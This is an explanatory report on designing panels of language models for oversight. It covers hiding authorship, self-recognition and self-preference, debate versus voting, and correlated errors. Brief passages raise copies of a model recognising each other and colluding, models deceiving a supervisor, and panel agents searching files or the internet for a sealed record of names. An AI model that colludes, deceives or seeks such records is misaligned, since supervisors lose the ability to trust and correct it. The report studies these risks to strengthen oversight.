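Rewriting the reviews in neutral academic English helped only partly. With GPT-6 Luna, the right paper still came first for 20.5% of reviews and reached the top ten for 49.7%. Wang and Luo measured the clues in bits, where one bit doubles the probability given to the right paper compared with guessing. Rewriting cut the style clues from 0.43 bits to 0.17, but the subject-matter clues hardly changed (1.12 to 1.09). The program had not been trained on rewritten reviews, so an attacker who prepared for them might do better.

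Subject matter gives away more about who wrote something on F1000, which covers many disciplines, than on a panel where everyone discusses one question. But a panel has far fewer candidates. If only D and E noticed that the dose doubles at age zero, an unnamed criticism that mentions this must come from one of them, and the clue can't be hidden without deleting the criticism.

### Whether models recognise their own answers

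A panel member has no labelled examples to learn from, and the evidence on how well models recognise their own writing without such examples is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models read 1,000 texts, 100 by each of them. The models had to say whether they had written a text and, in a separate task, which of the ten had. A later paper by St. Amand and colleagues reports that most were close to chance at naming the author, and that they tended to credit well-known model families whoever had written the text. A reader may therefore still guess at an author when the name is removed, and guess wrongly.

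*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to how researchers ask models to identify their own text. In tests of up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, models recognised their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one. They also did better when the texts appeared in the user's message rather than as the model's own earlier turns. An anonymised panel discussion, in which each member reads several answers in one prompt, resembles the easier conditions.

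Part of this success comes from models' tendency to claim to have written whichever text they think is better. Their accuracy was nearly perfect against much weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated each model's accuracy against an opponent with the same rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. In the two-text comparison, 21 of 23 model configurations were above chance, 17 of them clearly so. The same tendency may still explain some of this accuracy, because two models with equal ratings can write answers of unequal quality.

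A further experiment suggests that recognising its own text can cause a model to favour it. After researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to recognise its own text, the model, acting as a judge, ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher. When they trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher. But Llama-3.1-8B ranked its own answers lower after most kinds of training.

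### How much models favour themselves

Several studies have found that models choose their own wrong answers over other models' right ones. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models judge pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions, where one answer in each pair was the judge's own. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, when its true rate was 66%.

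This apparent self-preference has a simpler explanation than vanity. A model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to it badly too, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge likes the replacement just as much, it was not favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

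The remainder varies a lot. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers to general exam questions a 65.4% chance of being better, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. This 23-point excess comes from only 58 questions. Roytburg and colleagues also re-tested three models in Mahbub and Feng's set-up, where the excess disappeared for two and was 6.5 points for the third, Llama-4-Scout.

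For the dose program, A would therefore probably rate B's "safe" answer almost as highly as its own. Better anonymisation can reduce any extra weight A gives to a text because A wrote it, but it cannot correct A's poor judgement of the question.

None of these experiments tested whether a model favours answers from its own family. It might, since models in the same family write alike and one could mistake another's text for its own. St. Amand and colleagues also suggest that copies of one model, serving as author and evaluator, could recognise each other and collude. Hiding names may not prevent this when a panel includes several copies of a model or when the judge is a copy of a panel member.

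### Making authors harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to have a model outside the panel rewrite the answers, and even a small change can help. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model replace two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. In four models they added as a check, accuracy rose by 3 to 7 percentage points on questions the judge had got wrong. The swaps affected judges much less when neither answer was their own, so the gain did not come mainly from making the text worse.

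The same change can also make a judge doubt its own answer when that answer is right. Across both kinds of question, accuracy rose for six of nine models but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's answer, but a panel's organiser would have to alter every answer, because each model that writes an answer also reads the panel's answers.

A fuller paraphrase backfired in their study. When the judge rewrote its rival's answer so that both were in the judge's style, it recognised and favoured its own answer more often. With no difference in style, it apparently chose the answer it agreed with. An outside paraphraser might not have the same effect.

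Paraphrasing can also damage an argument. "The dose doubles when the age is zero" might become "the program may miscalculate in unusual cases", which is harder to check and easier to dismiss. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle computer programs, about 2% of the new versions no longer matched the originals' output on the test cases. They could find and discard these versions by running the code, but no such test exists for prose.

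A fixed template removes differences in layout, which by themselves help to identify a model, but it removes little else. Sun and colleagues told the four small models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and their program still identified the right model 93.0% of the time. An instruction to use plain text without lists or bold type reduced the figure to 91.4%. A strict word limit may also cut steps that a reader needs in order to check the reasoning.

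Summaries hide authorship best, but only because they discard content. The mediator in *Scalable Delphi* goes further and merges the experts' arguments into one unattributed text. One model then controls what everyone else reads, and it could leave out the point about age zero.

An organiser can stop models from voting for their own answers instead of disguising the answers. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2024 rank all six models' unnamed answers, shown in random order. On one set of general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.0 out of 6 on average, while the others ranked it 3.9. The researchers then combined the rankings into the order that contradicted the fewest pairwise preferences. Haiku's average place was 3.98 with self-rankings included and 4.02 without them. On the three question sets that GPT-4 had written for the study, the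 largest change for any model was 0.31 places.

Self-votes therefore mattered little in a panel of six, though they could still decide a close vote. Excluding them puts minorities at a disadvantage. If D were the only member to call the program unsafe, its answer would start with no votes. The rule also doesn't exclude votes between copies of the same model. If A and B are copies, A's vote for B's answer is close to a self-vote.

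Showing the answers in random order takes little effort and stops readers from recognising their own answer by its position. The organiser should draw a new order for each reader and each round, or a label such as "Opinion 2" will come to identify one member. But members can then no longer refer to one another's answers by number across rounds. Shuffling also leaves style and content unchanged, so these can still reveal who wrote an answer.

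### What readers lose without names

Knowing which model wrote an answer can help a reader judge whether it is right. Suppose two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is right 90% of the time on such questions and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The more reliable model is then right in about 86% of their disagreements. A reader who finds both arguments equally convincing and doesn't know who wrote them has only a 50% chance of picking the right answer.

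Choi and colleagues used their Qwen-7B panel with personas to test whether the panel uses expertise less well on medical questions when labels no longer show which answers are a member's own and which are a peer's. With labels, members adopted the "doctor" persona's answer in 52% of disagreements and the general "assistant" persona's answer in 64%. Without labels, both rates fell by about a third, to 35% and 43%. Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymisation did not meaningfully impair the use of experts in this set-up.

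But both personas got about 80% of the questions right alone, so neither was the expert and there was no reason to prefer the doctor. The samples may also have been very small, because the published rates exactly match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant. Choi and colleagues say that identity can be useful where it reflects real differences in expertise, and they leave larger gaps to future work.

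An organiser can still use some of this information without showing names to the panel, by giving more weight to the votes of models with better records. This doesn't help during the discussion, where a weak model may still reject a strong model's correct argument.

### Keeping a sealed record

The supervisor has other reasons to want the names afterwards. They show whether D and E, which agreed, are copies of one model. If one model keeps making the same mistake, the organiser needs to know which one to replace. Checking whether models favour themselves or their copies also requires knowing which model wrote each answer.

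A compromise is to hide the names from the participants but keep them in a sealed record. The program gives each text a random code and stores the list matching codes to authors where neither the panel nor the judge can read it. It also stores the original wording of any text it paraphrases and the order in which each reader saw the answers. The supervisor opens the record only after the verdict is final, so the names cannot influence the verdict but are available for a later review.

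The studies discussed here do not test this arrangement. Gao and colleagues come close. They showed the models unnamed answers while keeping a record of the names, which let them compare each model's assessment of itself with its peers' assessments of it. But they did not compare a sealed record with open names or with no record, or test whether a sealed record helps a supervisor catch errors.

A record of names can also leak. Wang and Luo report that a flaw in the reviewing platform OpenReview exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reports of attempted collusion, intimidation and bribery followed. AI agents on a panel could look for such a record if they have access to files or the internet, so the organiser should store it on a system they cannot reach.

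## Setting the rounds: order, feedback and when to stop

After hiding the names, the organiser has to decide what each model reads and when. The combined procedure is one way to do this, but each choice has alternatives, and researchers have directly compared only some of them.

### Independent first answers

If B reads A's answer before writing its own, nobody can tell afterwards whether B's "safe" is its own judgement about the dose program or copied from A's. Having each model write its first answer without seeing the others' avoids this. Counting those first answers also gives the organiser a baseline: what the panel would have decided without discussion.

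A panel's first answers show its uncertainty better than its final ones. In *Scalable Delphi*'s test on ransomware questions, five simulated experts played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question at first, but by only 0.5 after reading a summary of one another's views. When two different models played the same expert, their estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 at the end, because each panel ran on one model and never read the other panel's views. An organiser who looked only at one panel's final estimates would see near-unanimity on questions where another model still disagreed. The researchers therefore recommend treating first-round spread and disagreement between models as the warning signs.

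### Simultaneous or sequential turns

In simultaneous turns, all members read the previous round and then write at the same time. In sequential turns, they write one after another, and each reads everything written so far. Sequential turns allow an immediate reply to a criticism, but they make the result depend on the order in which members write.

The belief counts used earlier show how the order of answers can affect the result. D starts with a count of 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", and each answer it reads adds 1 to the matching count. If D writes fourth, after A, B and C have all said "safe", its counts are 3 and 5, and its chance of giving the right answer falls from 60% to 37.5%. If D writes first about the same program, A, B and C all read about patients aged zero before they answer.

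The panel experiments described below mostly use simultaneous turns, and none compares them with sequential turns. The case for simultaneous turns therefore rests on the reasoning above and on the advantage researchers have measured for speaking first in front of a judge.

If turns have to be sequential, a program should draw the order at random, because language models are bad at choosing randomly. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an AI examiner that was told to pick one of eight case studies at random. In one week it picked the same case in six of seven exams.

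### What the models read between rounds

The organiser can pass on statistics, a summary or the full texts. Statistics alone would tell D and E that they are outnumbered three to two, but would give A, B and C no reason to reconsider. Full texts would give everyone the argument about age zero, but would also repeat "safe" three times. A summary could hide the count by listing each argument once, or it could leave out the argument about age zero.

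*Scalable Delphi* uses the mediator's summary described earlier. Its full procedure runs as follows.

1. The organiser writes down the quantity to estimate, the evidence and the assumptions.
2. One language model plays five experts with different backgrounds. For cybersecurity these include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
3. Each expert separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
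4. The mediator sends all five the same summary.
5. Each expert revises its estimate.
6. The organiser takes the mean of the final estimates, or the median if a few extreme values would distort the mean.

The most impressive results come from a test that left out steps 4 and 5. Each panel answered only once, so the test did not measure the effect of feedback. The researchers asked panels to predict how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, given the scores of other agents. On three benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. They missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other agents missed by 12.3 to 20.0. The accuracy depended on what the models knew about the agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on one benchmark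 fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

Researchers used the full two-round procedure to repeat three studies of human experts. In one, experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would develop working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points on average and Claude's by 12.8, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Nobody knows the true values, so this comparison can only measure agreement with experts, which is weaker evidence than accuracy.

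Feedback can leave a mistake uncorrected, as happened with one question about ransomware. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the size of the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from the average over all attacks. The second round did not correct this, presumably because most of the panel had made the same mistake. The researchers found the mistake by reading the experts' reasons and largely fixed it by making the question clearer.

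#### Graders who read one another's reasons

Ipeirotis and Rizakos shared full texts between the models instead. At New York University, a voice AI gave students an oral exam, and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) graded the transcripts. Each model first graded alone, giving scores from 0 to 4 on five criteria with supporting quotations. It then read the other two models' assessments, labelled "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and either revised or confirmed its scores, again with evidence. Finally, Claude combined everything into one grade. There were 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

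| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All three graders gave the same score | 29% → 74% | 49% → 86% |
| Scores two or more points apart | 11% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.90 |
| Gemini's lead over Claude, out of 20 | 3.25 → 1.08 | 1.97 → 0.38 |

Agreement rose sharply, but perhaps only because the graders anchored on one another's scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they cannot rule this out, but they doubt it because the graders cited specific passages and because Gemini, the most lenient grader, changed its scores the most.

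The second of these reasons is weak, since graders simply moving towards the average would produce the same pattern. In autumn the average first scores were 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude, with a mean of 14.3. After the graders read their peers' assessments, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points, while GPT-5's rose by 0.3 and Claude's by 0.9. Gemini and Claude had each moved about two-thirds of the way to the mean, and GPT-5 about half. The mean stayed at 14.3, so the exchange brought the graders closer together without making the panel as a whole stricter or more lenient.

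No graders saw only the scores without the reasons, so the study could not separate anchoring from persuasion. It also had no correct grades to compare the results against. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, although the instructor accepted most of the lower scores after reading the evidence for them.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos propose that a person review an exam if Claude and GPT-5 still differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two points from their midpoint. In spring, this rule flagged one exam in 37. If the graders had merely converged, the rule would miss cases that their first scores would have revealed.

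#### Whether models use the criticism they receive

Feedback can also fail because the recipient ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared having models broadcast criticisms to one another with having a separate reviewer comment on the solution, using mathematics problems. When the first solution was wrong, broadcasting led to a repair in 25.7% of cases and the separate reviewer in 11.0%.

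The separate reviewer's criticisms were more precise (0.861 against 0.644), but the useful ones changed the next solution only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% under broadcasting. Because its criticisms had less influence, false alarms were also easier to resist. An organiser who makes D's objection hard for A to ignore will make mistaken objections hard to ignore as well. One compromise is to require a written reply to every criticism without requiring a change of answer.

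Critics also need to read the work itself. In *ARIS* (2026), a system in which AI models carry out research projects, the reviewer opens the files directly and never relies on the author's summary, because otherwise it would be assessing the author's framing. For the dose program, D should receive the code, not just A's account of it.

### Opposing sides or a shared search

Fixed sides guarantee that a model defends each answer until the end, but they also force a model to keep defending an answer after seeing its flaw. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weak judge does better if the models may concede.

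One study used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right. In the adversarial version, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the specific premise or step on which they differed. After each exchange, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and they stopped once they agreed or after five rounds. The judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the transcript and chose an answer.

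| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge reads both models' separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge reads an adversarial exchange | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge reads a cooperative exchange | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| The better of the two models, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, the judge's accuracy was 49.2% when the models argued against each other, about what it would get by picking between the two answers at random. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models cooperated, and cooperation did better in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But with GPT-4o and Claude, the judge was most accurate when the models had not interacted at all, and always trusting Claude would have been more accurate still. Only the second pair gained something from interacting that neither model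 had alone.

The judges also had little to do in the cooperative version. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models agreed on the right answer, and more than a third of the time they did not. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and they also assume the models are honest. A supervisor worried about deception would lose the open disagreement that might have exposed it.

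Cooperation helped less as judges got better. For GPT-4o and Claude, it helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points on average but hurt the two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can get useful information from a conflict that would only confuse a weaker one.

A second comparison, which did not involve a weak judge, had a similar result. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model (the "judges" of the title) discussed questions such as which of two answers is better, then revised their own answers and voted as a panel. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this cooperative discussion beat an adversarial format with opposing sides and a moderator by 3 to 14 points on all five question sets tested. The adversarial format also did worse than a plain vote on all five. Hu and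 colleagues suggest that giving both sides equal time lets the wrong side be equally persuasive.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) have models work together to find errors in an answer, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' method the models have to settle which of two answers is right. Error detection is closer to what the hospital manager needs, since D and E point out a fault in the program rather than propose a rival program.

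An organiser can keep some of the benefits of both formats by letting the models concede and showing the judge their first and last answers. If D gives in to A, the judge can still see that D initially objected, and can ask why D dropped the objection.

### Length limits

A cap on length keeps an exchange readable and stops wordy models from filling most of it. In *Scalable Delphi*, GPT-5.1's reasons averaged 736 characters, Claude's 414 and human experts' 234, so without a cap GPT-5.1 would write about three times as much as a person.

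There is hardly any evidence on where to set the cap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limited contributions to 50 words in three-round debates between people and AI models, but did not compare this with other limits. Jiang and colleagues offer an indirect hint. On their hardest questions, separate arguments from GPT-4o and Claude helped the judges more than either kind of exchange did, perhaps because a long back-and-forth is hard to follow.

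Short limits also suit criticisms better than first answers, which may need room for a complete chain of reasoning. "If the patient's age is zero, the program doubles the dose" takes eleven words, and the manager can test it, but showing that the program is safe at every age may take pages.

### Whether discussion improves on a vote

The number of rounds matters only if discussion adds something to the first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li tested whether it does in *Debate or Vote* (2025), using panels of five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy. Every discussion ended with a majority vote.

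| | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each reads only some peers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central model combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without discussion did best for both models, and extra rounds made the results worse. The central model did particularly badly. It had more power than a Delphi mediator because it wrote the updated answer itself, but the result is still a reason to avoid routing everything through one model.

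Most of the accuracy Qwen-7B lost by discussing instead of voting came from two sets of mathematics questions. On arithmetic, a vote was right 99% of the time, while the panel was right only 67% of the time after five rounds of discussion. On the other five sets, two rounds of discussion did slightly better than a vote, averaging 70.3% against 69.1%. For Llama-8B, voting still did better on those five.

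#### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with the belief counts described earlier, but here every answer a model reads adds exactly 1, whoever wrote it. Suppose a model's counts add up to n, and a share p of them is for the right answer. It then reads m answers, each of which is right with average probability p. On average mp of these are right, so the model's expected new belief in the right answer is

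(np + mp) / (n + m) = p

The belief is, on average, exactly what it was. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

If D has counts of 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", p is 60%. Suppose D then receives five answers from models with the same counts. On average, three of them answer "unsafe", which brings D's counts to 6 and 4 and leaves p at 60%. In a single discussion, all five might answer "unsafe", which would raise p to 80%, or none might, which would lower it to 30%. The gains and losses cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

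Discussion can still make a vote less accurate, even if it makes no individual model less accurate. Five independent models that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and their average belief has not changed, the final vote is right only 60% of the time, because the panel now has one opinion instead of five.

The result depends on three assumptions:

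- Every answer moves the reader by the same amount, however good or bad its argument.
- The models that a member reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the member does.
- Each model gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the counts.

The first assumption is the least realistic and the most important. Belief in the right answer rises from round to round if right arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones, and falls if wrong arguments are more fluent. "The dose doubles at age zero" may well be a right argument that persuades, because a reader can check it in the code. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by freezing every answer as soon as it was right, which nobody could do in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. After five rounds, Qwen-7B's average rose from about 71% to 83%.

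They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, a model kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, it copied the majority 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary discussion, but they reached about 76% after two rounds, and neither beat a plain vote. In the dose program, both would also strengthen the wrong majority.

The second assumption fails in a panel of unequal models, where weaker members gain from reading stronger ones and stronger members lose. Choi and colleagues extend the theory to such panels and find that a measure of the group's combined belief still stays the same on average. When they gave the copies different personas, voting still beat two rounds of discussion on mathematics, by 93.7% to 80.3%. On medical questions, discussion beat voting by 84.2% to 82.4%.

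#### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Hu and colleagues prove the opposite, that discussion beats a majority vote. They assume that at least one first answer rests on the correct understanding of the question, and that such an answer pulls the others towards the truth. Choi and colleagues leave out this pull towards the truth, so the two theories differ mainly on whether good arguments persuade more than bad ones.

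But the proof has a gap, because it treats the first vote as roughly as accurate as an average voter, with a correction that becomes negligible in large panels. A vote can be much more accurate than its voters, and the difference can grow with the size of the panel. On Choi and colleagues' arithmetic questions, one copy of Qwen-7B was right 81% of the time, while a vote of five copies was right 99% of the time.

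Hu and colleagues' experiments modestly support discussion over voting. Discussion beat a vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and question set, lost in 6 and tied in 1, but most of the differences are within the margins of error. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six sets, while Llama-8B lost 7.8 points on one. This may be because stronger models are better at recognising a good argument, but one strong model is too few to establish that.

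#### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger failure of deliberation. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted answers to 270 questions. The researchers compared four ways of reaching a final answer and repeated the whole experiment three times.

| Method | Win rate | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads all five drafts and picks the best | 82.5% | 6,400 |
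| GPT-4o-mini ranks the five unnamed drafts | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| A model scores each draft on several criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| A defender argues for each draft, then GPT-4o picks | 13.8% | 15,884 |

Kaushal and Singh conclude that deliberation costs more and performs worse, even when the questions are hard or the drafts disagree.

This conclusion is unreliable because GPT-4o picked the winning method's answers and then judged which method had won, so it was largely judging its own choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku, used as a check, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 68.4% of the time. The win rates measure preference rather than accuracy, even though the questions had reference answers. They also add up to about 100% across the four methods, which does not fit the description of separate comparisons between each method and the first method.

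Two of the three deliberative methods involved no exchange between models, and no model revised its answer in any of the three. The study therefore tests ways of selecting a draft and provides little evidence about panel discussion. It does suggest that an organiser with access to a capable judge should check whether the rounds produce better results than showing that judge the first answers.

### Convergence to the majority

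*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) offers a theory of why panels drift towards whatever most members already think. Under this theory, a model that reads several answers favours the understanding of the question that best accounts for all of them, and each answer multiplies the odds of the understanding it fits.

Suppose each "safe" doubles the odds that D gives to "safe", and each "unsafe" halves them. A split of three to two then doubles the odds of the wrong answer. In a panel of fifty, the same proportions give a split of thirty to twenty, which multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. The larger panel may contain no new argument, but D will almost always follow its majority because of the repetition. Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar answers grows without limit, they outweigh both the other answers and the question itself. They also prove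 that expected accuracy falls as more members share a misconception. Adding models is unlikely to help if their training gave them the same misconception.

One experiment tested the pull of the majority by showing models eleven prepared responses and varying how many gave a particular answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

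Estornell and Liu proposed three remedies: passing on only the most varied answers, passing on only those most relevant to the question, and having a model correct misconceptions in each answer before the other models read it. With all three, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 69% on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 63% for ordinary discussion and 61% for one copy. Some of the remedies made results worse when used alone.

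Hu and colleagues later tried the first remedy, passing on five varied answers out of seven, and found no consistent gain. They suggest that questions with only two or three possible answers leave little variety to select. A stricter version might still be useful for the dose program. Every member would read one argument for "safe" and one for "unsafe", without seeing how many members gave each answer. But if the selected "unsafe" argument left out age zero, A would not see the point that could change its answer.

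### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when everyone agrees. This saves time, but it also ends the discussion as soon as a minority gives in. If D and E yield in the second round, the manager receives five answers of "safe", and there is no third round in which anyone might return to the objection.

Another rule is to stop when a reviewer is satisfied. By default, *ARIS* ends its loop when the reviewer's score exceeds 6 out of 10 and the author has dealt with every critical point, or after four rounds. This rule suits work that improves through revision, but its reliability depends on how well the reviewer judges the work.

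Hu and colleagues designed a statistical rule that stops when further rounds no longer change the results. It works in four steps.

1. After each round, count how many of the seven models are right on each question. Across a whole question set, this shows how often none, one, two and so on up to seven are right.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these counts. The curve combines two beta-binomial distributions, which lets it have one peak for questions that most of the panel gets wrong and another for questions that most of it gets right.
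3. Compare the curve with the previous round's, using the largest gap between their running totals (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If the estimated share of cases with accuracy below one half moves from 40% to 43%, for example, the gap at that point is 0.03.
4. Stop when the largest gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

With a maximum of ten rounds, the rule stopped the debate after two to eight, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than with all ten. But a fixed limit of three rounds did almost as well. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule used four to eight rounds and was 0.03 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the three-round limit, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

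The rule does not work for deciding when to stop discussing the dose program. It requires knowing which answers are right, and it requires many questions because it is based on the pattern across a whole set. Stability also doesn't show that the answers are right. On one benchmark, most panels had converged by the second round to either seven right answers or seven wrong ones, and both outcomes are stable.

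An organiser could still use the rule on test questions with known answers to choose a fixed number of rounds for the real ones. A variant that tracks how many members change their answers would not need the right answers, but it would count members who merely gave in along with those who were persuaded. On present evidence, two or three rounds are a reasonable upper limit for a panel. Choi and colleagues' panels lost accuracy after the second round, and Hu and colleagues' gained almost nothing after the third. In some tests zero rounds worked best, so the organiser should include a plain vote on the first answers among the options.

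## Choosing the panel and counting its votes

A plain vote on the first answers takes the least compute of any way to settle a question, and in several of the experiments above it did better than discussion. Its reliability depends on how often each member is right and how often members are wrong on the same questions.

### What independent votes are worth

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three can be the one that errs. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five such models and 87.4% with seven.

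Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the majority's accuracy rises with every two voters added and approaches 100%, provided that the voters are independent and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. If that chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, five independent models that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

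### When members are wrong together

If models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same errors, their vote is also right 70% of the time, whether there are five of them or fifty.

Keeping the models apart while they answer does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise, because voters who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts and methods that mislead them all. For language models, overlapping training data is a likely shared source of error. A, B and C never saw one another's first answers about the dose program, but all three may have learned to test such programs with ordinary ages.

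Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one model's errors say nothing about another's and 1 if the models always err together. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give the variance of the share of wrong votes for n members with error rate e:

e(1 − e)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For m independent members the variance would be e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

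m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Panel of 5 | Panel of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

However large the panel, the effective number never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2, fifty models are worth less than five independent ones.

The formula measures how much the share of right votes fluctuates, not how accurate the vote is. Five independent models that are usually wrong have an effective number of 5, but their vote is still less accurate than one of them alone. The formula also accounts only for how pairs of models err together, while the vote depends on how the whole panel errs. Two invented panels, in which each model is right 70% of the time and r is about 0.19, show how much this matters.

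- In the "copying" panel, all the models give one shared answer to 19% of the questions and answer the rest independently. They are right 70% of the time on both kinds.
- In the "trick question" panel, the models always answer independently. Each is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading.

| | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of a huge panel is right |
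|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83.7% | 100% |
| Copying | 81.1% | 94% |
| Trick questions | 78.6% | 80% |
| Identical errors | 70% | 70% |

The formula gives both invented panels the same effective number, 2.8 for five members and just over 5 for a very large panel. But adding members helps the copying panel a great deal and the trick-question panel hardly at all, because more votes on the misleading questions only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

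Trick questions are the more worrying case for oversight, because a supervisor most needs help with questions that mislead capable models. The dose program may well be such a case, since most ways of testing it would show nothing wrong.

### Why a good panel usually looks divided

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a panel can split often even when its majority is almost always right, so a three-to-two vote does not mean that the panel has failed. The paper counts a vote as split when each side has at least two votes, and assumes that the advisers are independent and equally accurate. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split on 61% of questions. Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes it more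 likely that at least two advisers are wrong.

If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, splits become more common than correct majorities as the panel grows. This happens at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time. A split panel often still has a correct majority.

The size of the majority is still informative. The same arithmetic gives these figures for five independent models that are each right 70% of the time.

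| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% |

A three-to-two majority is exactly as reliable as a single model, because the two dissenting votes cancel two of the other three. Reliability depends only on the margin, whatever the size of the panel. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. The manager therefore has little reason to trust the panel's "safe" more than a single model's answer, though the split is no reason to think that the panel is broken.

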